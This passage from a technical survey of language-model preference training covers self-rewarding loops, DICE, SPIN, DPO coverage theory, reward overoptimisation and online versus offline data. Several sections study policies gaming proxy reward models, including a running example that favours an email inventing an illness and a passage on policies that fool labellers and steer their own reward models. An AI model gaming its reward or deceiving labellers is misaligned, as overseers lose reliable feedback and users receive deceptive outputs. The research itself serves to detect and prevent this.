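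The wording of the judging prompt affected agreement with human rankings more than self-training did. Agreement fell from 65.1% to 26.6% when the same model used a prompt that described five levels of quality instead of one that added up points. Guessing would get about half the pairs right if there were no ties. Ties may have lowered the figure, but the correlation with the human rankings was also negative (−0.18). Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additive prompt is easier because it breaks the judgment into parts.

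The grades GPT-4 gave the model's answers in mathematics, code and reasoning rose slightly, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark with known answers, fell by 2.6 points. The researchers attribute the weak gains partly to the seed prompts, few of which involved reasoning. They also conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That would fit the judging prompt, since asking a model whether its solution is well organised does not help it solve a problem it could not already solve.

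### What came from outside the loop

The loop used no new human labels, but it still depended on people and other models. People wrote the seed answers and ranked the answers used to build the judging examples. Researchers chose the five standards. A fixed model wrote the prompts, although the team found in a small test that M1, M2 and M3 could all write usable ones. The team used Claude 2, a model from another developer, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the latest checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous checkpoint's answers.

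Without the judging examples, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. The resulting ties left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. The policy still improved over the supervised baseline, but by much less than it did with the examples.

Yuan and colleagues also tried keeping only the good responses, adding 11,254 with perfect scores to the supervised training data and running no DPO. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so the model's scores helped only when it also learned from responses it had scored badly.

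### Other ways to decide which response wins

Several methods keep a similar loop but change how responses are judged. In Meta-Rewarding, for example, the model also grades its own judgments. DICE replaces the prompted score with the implicit reward from DPO, SPIN replaces it with a fixed rule, and process-based self-rewarding replaces it with comparisons of single reasoning steps.

| Method | Preferred text | Rejected text | What decides |
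|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, original form | Best of the model's four responses | Worst of the four | The model's score under a judging prompt |
| DICE | Best of the model's 16 responses | Worst of the 16 | The implicit reward, minus a penalty for length |
| SPIN | The answer in the dataset | The model's own answer | A fixed rule: the dataset wins |
| Process-based self-rewarding | Best of the model's six candidate next steps | Worst of the six | The model's comparisons of the steps, two at a time |

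#### DICE

A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward that can score any response, including ones that no dataset contains. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu et al., 2024) uses this reward to label new pairs. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt. Before any correction for length, the winner is the response whose log-probability the previous round of training raised most, and the loser is the one whose log-probability it raised least or lowered most. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the new policy and its predecessor define the next implicit reward.

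Implicit rewards inherit a bias toward longer responses. In the first round, preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for each character, set so that preferred and rejected responses have about the same average length. Suppose the last round raised the log-probability of a 300-character response by 12 and lowered that of a 200-character response by 3. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.2 and −0.3. At 0.023 per character, the value found for one model, the penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. The shorter response now scores higher, at −4.9 compared with −5.7 for the longer one.

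DICE also mixes in pairs from the original preference dataset, because a model trained only on its own judgements may keep reinforcing what it already favours. An even mixture worked best for Zephyr 7B, one of the two models tested.

On AlpacaEval 2.0 with a correction for length, two rounds raised Zephyr's win rate from 12.69% to 20.71% and that of a Llama 3 8B model from 18.20% to 27.55%. With a prompted self-judge, the same models reached 14.14% and 21.80%. Length can substantially inflate the results of self-rewarding training. With the prompted judge, Zephyr's win rate rose by 7.2 points before the correction but by only 1.5 points after it.

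The implicit reward does not fully explain DICE's lead. Without a length penalty or old pairs, Zephyr reached only 13.32% after the first round, below the 15.36% reached in one round with the prompted judge. Some direct evidence does support the reward itself. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses, it matched GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preference data. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

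*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses self-rewarding training with a simplified implicit reward, which drops the reference model and keeps only the log-probability of the response. The paper proves that a single round can fail when the model spreads its probability thinly, for instance when its most likely response has a probability of 0.01. Over repeated rounds, the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially. Failure here means that the model gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less, whether or not that response is correct. The proof also does not cover a judge that follows a written prompt, because such a judge may rank a less likely response first.

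#### SPIN

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPIN, a method that needs no judge. SPIN starts from a supervised fine-tuning dataset, which has one good answer per prompt and no comparisons. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and SPIN always labels the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's as rejected. Training applies the DPO loss to these pairs, with the previous version of the model as the reference. The new model then writes the next set of rejected answers.

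Ideally, this process ends with a model whose answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. Suppose the dataset contains answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, while the model starts with an even split. With the equivalent of β set to 2, the optimum of the first round gives A a probability of 0.75, and that of the second gives it 0.84. Later rounds approach 0.9 without passing it, so the model's answers can get no better than the dataset's. The method's description calls the winning answers human, but the experiments used UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI models, so in practice the quality of those models' answers was the limit.

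SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from data the model had already been trained on. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point. The difference is surprising because both methods train the model toward the same distribution. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that replacing SPIN's logistic loss with a linear one makes its gradient identical, on average, to that of supervised fine-tuning.

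The proof depends on what happens when training pushes down the probability of a model's own samples. If a policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, it samples A nine times as often as B, but each push against A shifts the balance between them only a ninth as far as a push against B. The pushes therefore cancel, leaving only the pull towards the dataset's answers.

The pushes cancel only when the losing answers are sampled from the current policy. SPIN samples them from the model as it was at the start of the round, so the pushes stop cancelling once the policy has changed. With a linear loss, they could then drive the log-probability of those answers towards minus infinity, which is why Chen and colleagues chose a logistic loss. The theorem shows that pairing a good answer with the model's own adds no information about quality by itself, but it does not rule out a real advantage for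 SPIN as they ran it.

#### Judging one step at a time

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics. A single score for a long solution is hard to get right and does not show where the mistake is. In the paper's test with GPT-4o as the judge, scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation at a rate of 0.32, while comparisons of two individual steps agreed at a rate of 0.88.

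In one method, the model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution and compares each with the other five. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest form a preference pair. The model adds the winning step to the solution and repeats the process. If all six have the same number of wins, it discards the previous step and goes back. DPO then trains the model on each pair, given the problem and the steps that came before.

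The team compared this with ordinary self-rewarding on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | Seed model | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole responses | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole responses | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

About four fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from solving eight more problems across two contests, which had 30 and 40 problems. The 7B model's rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH is better evidence because that benchmark is much larger.

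This loop also began with a good deal of outside help. OpenAI's o1 divided 28,889 worked solutions into steps. For the judging examples, the team trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps, and used it to pick pairs of good and bad steps. They then had o1 explain which step was better and kept the roughly 4,700 cases in which its judgment matched the reward model's. After training on most of these, the 7B model judged 92.8% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 57.2%. Three rounds of self-training improved the model's mathematics, but its judging accuracy stayed about the same, at 92.2%.

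## What happens when a model moves away from the data its feedback was learned on?

Distribution shift causes different problems in offline DPO and in RLHF with a frozen reward model. Collecting fresh labels reduces the shift but also lets the policy influence what its next reward model learns.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose the student's question about the late assignment has three possible answers. A recommends an honest apology, B recommends a rude reply, and C recommends a polite email that invents an illness. Labellers compared only A and B and preferred A. The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third.

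| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mostly A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.559 | 0.70 |
| Mostly C | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.559 | 0.57 |

Both trained policies make A 18 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss at any β. The mostly-C policy shows likelihood displacement, because A is less likely than it was before training.

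A penalty on KL divergence would not fix the problem in this example. The mostly-C policy is closer to the reference model than the mostly-A policy, because the reference model gives C the same probability as A. The penalty helps only when C is rare under the reference model. If the reference model gave C a probability of 0.01 and split the rest evenly between A and B, the divergence would be 3.34 for the mostly-C policy and 0.50 for the mostly-A policy.

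In RLHF, the reward model has to give C a score. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model scores A 2.9 above B. The best policy is the mostly-A one if it scores C level with B, and the mostly-C one if it scores C 1.5 above A. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons of A and B equally well, so the outcome depends on how the reward model generalises from honest and rude emails to an invented illness.

### How much does a dataset have to cover?

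Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs a dataset with much broader coverage than RLHF does. They assume that the reference model generated the stored pairs, so the data cover a response well if the reference model gives it a reasonable probability. They measure coverage by the ratio policy(y)/reference(y), which is large when a policy favours responses that are rare in the data.

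*Global coverage* means that this ratio never exceeds some constant G for any response under any possible policy. One possible policy always gives the reference model's rarest response, so G must be at least one divided by that response's probability under the reference model. *Local coverage* is a weaker condition that requires the ratio to be at most L only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

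The theorem also assumes that labellers follow Bradley and Terry's rule, that the true rewards have a finite range, and that the learned rewards are accurate on average for responses the reference model writes, with a mean squared error of ε. For DPO, the learned rewards are the implicit ones. For RLHF, the reward model's scores must also lie between −R and R. The results are as follows:

- DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at most a multiple of G√ε. Without global coverage there is no guarantee at all, because some policies meet the accuracy condition and still have an objective of minus infinity.
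- RLHF falls short by at most a multiple of L√ε, where L applies to policies with a KL divergence of up to 2R/β.

An example with three possible responses, A, B and C, shows how DPO can fail. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO learns a policy whose implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low. The policy still has the right odds between A and B, but because an implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, an error of 0.1 leaves each response with only e^(−1), or 37%, of its optimal probability. The remaining 63% of the probability goes to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

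RLHF cannot reach that policy. In its closed-form optimum, the log-ratio of each response is r/β − log Z. When scores lie between −R and R, each term has magnitude at most R/β, which gives the limit of 2R/β. C's probability also stays at zero.

Much of this advantage comes from assuming that the reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if a reward model could give C an unlimited score. They consider unlimited scores unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward.

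Real language models also give every response some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but it is of no practical use. There are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability below 10^(−510), and G is larger than 10^510. Local coverage can be poor too. A policy with a KL divergence of only 5 from the reference model can give 1% probability to a response that is e^500 times less likely under the reference model.

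The theorem describes the worst policy that the data allow, which training may never produce. Moving probability to unseen responses can also be useful. In an example with a linear model, Song and colleagues show that DPO can raise the probability of a best response that is missing from the dataset, while lowering the probability of both responses in each pair in the dataset.

### Adding unlabelled responses to DPO

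Song and colleagues propose *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), which gives DPO some of RLHF's protection. HyPO applies the DPO loss to the stored pairs. At each step, it also samples new responses from the current policy and uses them to estimate and penalise the KL divergence. These responses don't have to be judged, and HyPO doesn't use a reward model or a critic.

On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO had a final KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO. Its win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount, though PPO still had higher win rates in the same setting. With Llama 3 8B, HyPO's clearest benefit was on MT-Bench, where DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75 and HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

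HyPO helps when the reference model rarely gives the bad responses. In the first table, where the reference model gives C as often as A, HyPO's penalty would favour the mostly-C policy.

### Overoptimising a frozen reward model

Bounded scores keep an RLHF policy within a certain distance of the reference model, but the scores can still be wrong within that distance. *Overoptimisation* is training past the point where higher reward model scores stop meaning better responses. Finding that point with human labels would be expensive.

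Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

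They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

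reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The gold score starts at zero for both methods. The constant a determines how fast it rises at first, and b determines how fast the gain diminishes. Both constants vary by method and proxy. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 150 responses. With 22,000 responses, it has fallen to 0.75, even though the proxy's score is still rising. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20 and returns to zero by 148.

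Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far, but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

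The curves help distinguish distribution shift from noisy feedback. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, choosing responses with high proxy scores would partly select for noise that raises the score. Only half of each gain in proxy score would be real, but the gold score would never fall. A decline requires either a different kind of noise or errors that grow as responses become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues think growing errors are mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The team inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not measure the shift itself.

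The gold model is also only a stand-in. If human labels differ from what people really want, the experiment misses that difference.

### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the benefit of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that developers allow, the gain in true reward is at most

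σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, carry no information about any others. A policy can at most find the best of those responses, and the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(2 log n). Increasing M from 1,000 to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so the limit rises by a factor of about 1.4. The formula also suggests increasing K in line with log M, because a larger K brings no further gain and leaves more room for overoptimisation.

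To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish sharply, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer in tests with larger proxies.

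The team trained no policies. All the responses came from the starting model, and the proxy only selected or reweighted them. Reinforcement learning can move the policy further from the data than this. The theory also treats the reward of each response as independent, so comparing responses A and B gives no information about response C, whereas real reward models do generalise to C, sometimes correctly.

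### DPO overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the margin reaches a set size. For each method, they tried seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

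Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small enough for the policy to move far, most runs peaked in the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence did about as well. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

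Developers would have trouble spotting the decline from the training statistics, because for DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was almost unrelated to the win rate. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so long answers were not the only cause.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which doesn't determine how much probability unseen responses receive. Their simplest case has one label for A over B and another for B over A. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimises the loss, including one that gives each a probability of 0.5 and one that almost always produces C. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of choices. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, so the problem can arise without a large language model or noisy labels.

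A recent remedy is to distrust high implicit rewards when separately trained models disagree on them. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into parts and train a small add-on to the model on each part, with a slightly modified DPO loss. They put the resulting implicit rewards on a common scale and use the lowest one for each response.

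Suppose training on two halves of a dataset had produced the mostly-A and mostly-C policies in the first table. When their implicit rewards are put on a common scale, they agree on A and B and differ only on C. Taking the lower reward for C gives exactly the mostly-A policy.

Barla and colleagues prove that this method, PEPO, can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Earlier versions of DPO with this guarantee required developers to know how likely the stored responses were under the model that wrote them, which they often can't know, for instance when some came from GPT-4. The proof applies to a finite table of prompts and responses, in which learning about one response does not affect another. PEPO did better than DPO in tests on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But the add-ons all start from the same model, so they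 may share an error about C that taking the lowest reward would not remove.

### Do fresh labels solve the problem?

In *iterated RLHF*, developers refit the reward model in each round to labels on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict its benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and every round has the same a and b, the final gold score is

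k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

The last term is the gain from retraining. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a policy that moves to a KL divergence of 148 in one round has a gold score of zero. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the score to about 6.8. That is almost four times the best score possible in one round, because the calculation assumes that each round raises the score as much as the first.

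Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the approach over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 pairs of the latest policy's responses. The team trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on these labels, then used PPO to train the policy on the proxy's scores. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

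| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest one, the average score of all of them, or one with averaged parameters | Little difference with small proxies |
| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend | Restarting from the original was most reliable |

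Iterated RLHF reduced overoptimisation. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive for every way of combining the data, provided that the policy restarted from the original policy each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth round.

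Policies that had overoptimised were hard to repair. When training continued from the latest policy, with data sampled from all rounds, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's responses had become less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Blending the latest policy with its starting point led to steady improvement, but the results stayed below those of a full restart.

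It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the labels being fresh. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the first proxy had learned from 1,000, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance. When Wolf and colleagues mixed in older rounds without enlarging the dataset, they did only slightly better than with the latest round alone, so quantity explains much of the advantage of pooling. Comparing the pooled data with 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses would isolate the effect of freshness.

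### A policy that shapes its reward model

With fresh labels, the policy also affects its own future rewards, because the reward model retrains on responses the policy generates. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a leader-follower game, in which the policy leads by producing responses and the reward model follows by fitting the labels on them.

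Writing a response y then has two effects on the policy's reward. The current reward model scores y, and y also enters the next training set, which changes the scores of later responses. The policy's full objective, apart from the usual KL penalty, uses

effective reward(y) = r(y) + steering term(y)

The steering term measures how adding slightly more of y to the reward model's training data would change the policy's average score by shifting the reward model's parameters. Standard iterated RLHF omits this term and treats each reward model as fixed.

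A simplified version follows only the effect of y on its own score. If the reward model learns true values by minimising squared error, this is

steering term(y) ≈ −( r(y) − U(y) ) × g(y)

U(y) is the true value of the response, and g(y) measures how easily retraining changes its score. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 2 to the email with the invented illness, whose true value is 0.5, and a score of 1 to the honest email, whose true value is 1.2. If g is 1 for both, the steering terms are −1.5 and +0.2. Standard RLHF favours the email with the invented illness because its score is higher. Adding the steering terms to the scores gives effective rewards of 0.5 and 1.2, which favour the honest email. The steering term lowers the reward for overrated responses because retraining will show that they are overrated.

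Without the steering term, the policy moves towards responses that the current reward model overrates, and those responses make up more of the next training set. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining can then reinforce the errors, a cycle they call *alignment collapse*. Their small-scale tests suggest that accurate labels can correct the errors if the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true values. If it is not, fitting the newest responses may create errors elsewhere for the policy to move to.

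In one of these tests, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space for the best point. A small neural network, retrained on a rolling set of 50 samples, scored its choices. Under standard RLHF, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away. A larger network substantially improved the result. Wolf and colleagues' best method instead keeps all the old comparisons and restarts the policy each round, and both differences probably help.

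The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. The simplified formula for this term requires the true value U(y), which developers do not have, so a second version estimates the term from the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, this version lowers its reward further, on the assumption that the response is still overrated.

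Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3.2 1B, using another copy of that model to simulate human labellers. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the one with the highest reward after any correction. A separate model then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The version that used the simulated labeller's preferences to compute the correction beat standard RLHF by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version that relied on past reward models beat it by 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

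The larger win is weak evidence for foresight because that version consulted the labeller when choosing among responses, which standard RLHF did not do. In the email example, the same kind of correction replaced the reward model's scores with the true values. The other version is a fairer test, but its lead is small. The one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The team also trained only the final layer of the reward model, which limits the model's flexibility and makes collapse more likely than it might be in a full-sized system.

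FPO also relies on accurate labels. The exact steering term gives a bonus to any response that will raise the policy's future scores, whether or not those higher scores are deserved. If the professor's student could fool the labeller with an invented illness, retraining would raise the score of such emails, and training the policy to anticipate this would encourage them further.

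## How much does it help to train on the model's current outputs, and why?

Iterated RLHF brings in new responses and new labels together, so either could cause an improvement. Researchers can isolate the effect of the responses by keeping the source of the labels the same and changing only where the responses come from, or how recent they are. In most of these experiments, training on the policy's own recent responses works better, but the advantage ranges from about 4 to 30 percentage points on the same benchmark, and for some models it reverses.

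### The same labels, used online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an early comparison at Google DeepMind using T5 models with 770 million parameters. Their four datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its labels as correct.

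The team trained the offline policies directly on these labels with the IPO loss. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then applied the same loss to pairs of outputs that the current policy generated and the smaller model judged.

At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. The design should have favoured the offline policies, because their labels came straight from the large model, while the online policies relied on an approximation of it. The team also tried several learning rates and penalty strengths offline but only one setting online.

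Tang and colleagues then tested whether online training does better because a changing policy writes a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run. The policy trained on them in random order did little better than one trained on the fixed dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm. The pairs seem to help most when they resemble what the policy would currently write.

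Training offline on better responses didn't close the gap either. The team generated pairs with the finished online policy, relabelled them with the large preference model and trained a new policy on them offline, but the new policy was only slightly better than the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

Online training also won when IPO was replaced with a loss that simply imitates the better response in each pair, except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training, so the variety of the responses may explain more of the gap than it did with IPO. The gap narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it did not close.

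The offline policies wrote worse responses than the online policies but were better at telling good responses from bad ones. Rankings based on the offline policies' log-ratios matched the labels for 60% to 70% of the stored pairs, compared with less than half for the online policies. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy barely predicted the win rate.

Likelihood displacement helps explain this, because offline training can teach a policy to rank a stored pair correctly while making both responses less likely. The log-probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in every run, and fell most in the offline runs. Online training changes the probabilities of responses that the policy is already likely to write, so it affects the policy's output more directly.

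### How often must the responses be refreshed?

Fully online training has to generate new responses after every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much of this is necessary. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses generated by a second copy, and after every s updates they copied the trained model's weights to the generator. Training is online when s is 1, semi-online when s is larger, and offline when they never update the generator. Even the offline model trained on responses from its own starting version, so the experiment measures the effect of stale responses rather than the effect of using another model's responses.

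In the mathematics runs, a program checked each final answer against the known one, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For general requests, the team used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and the team paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

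The team also ran *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm. Like RLOO, it has no critic and compares each response's reward with the average reward for that prompt.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | Unstable |
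| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Occasionally refreshing the training data with the current model's outputs recovers nearly all the benefit of online training. On Math500, refreshing every 100 updates closed the whole gap between offline and online DPO. On the larger NuminaMath test, it closed about 90% of the gap. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every 10 updates closed 95%. Offline DPO alone achieved roughly half of the online gain on each benchmark.

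The right refresh interval may depend on the amount of data and the training settings. Training was unstable with 100 updates between refreshes (s = 100). The 1,000 general prompts last only about 32 updates, so at that setting the policy would go through all of them about three times before the next refresh.

Semi-online training is also easier to run, because many machines can generate the responses for the next s updates in parallel. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding compromise, in which developers generate one batch of responses with the current policy before DPO begins and mix it with older pairs, so they don't need a judge during training.

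The mathematics comparison is confounded because semi-online and online DPO updated the reference model along with the model that generated the responses, while offline DPO kept the original reference. The first two could therefore move further from the original model for the same penalty. GRPO also kept the original reference model and scored about as well as online DPO, but its β, which sets the strength of that penalty, was only a hundredth as large. The AlpacaEval runs show the largest gap and give cleaner evidence, because every DPO policy in them had the same fixed reference model and the same β.

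The AlpacaEval win rate was still higher with online training than with offline training (62.8% versus 39.4%) when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as the judge. However, the policy trained online on general requests solved only 35.0% of Math500 problems, down from 47.4% before training. The new responses helped it score well with the reward model, but this didn't preserve its mathematical ability.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, found a much smaller advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a different frozen reward model. The length-corrected win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over fixed pairs, and to 45.4% after three rounds with new responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is close in size and design to the model that Lanchantin and colleagues used, so the prompts, reward model and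 training settings probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

On Reddit summaries, Kim and colleagues compared training on new responses in each of five rounds with training for five passes on the first round's responses. The policy that reused the first round's responses stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while the policy trained on new responses reached a much higher win rate.

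### When another model's responses work better

A weak model may learn more from responses that it did not write. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train three models on stored responses from UltraFeedback, on the models' own responses, or on both in sequence. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the responses. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

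| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored responses, one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored responses, two rounds | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored responses, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 gained most from training on its own responses, and a second round on them raised its win rate to 44.5%. Zephyr gained more from the stored responses at first. Training on its own responses added 5.6 points in the first round, but 12.5 points after a round on the stored ones. Phi-2 barely changed, and differences of about a point at these win rates could easily be noise on a benchmark with 805 prompts.

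Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, a model needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers. In the second, it has roughly learned the judge's preferences and benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can now generate itself. To decide which stage a model is in, they estimate whether the stored responses or the model's own are closer to what the judge prefers.

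Zephyr fits this account well. But the team placed Llama-3 in the second stage because training on its own responses worked better, so the stages partly restate the results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had also been through Meta's preference training, while this version of Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning.

A simpler reason is that a policy cannot learn to prefer a good response that it never produces. If it produces such a response 1% of the time, there is a 22% chance of at least one in 25 samples. At 0.01%, the chance is about 0.25%. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mostly reshaping what the model can already produce. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, a problem gave a preference pair only if the model produced both correct and incorrect answers. The team skipped the other problems, which made up about half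 of each batch.

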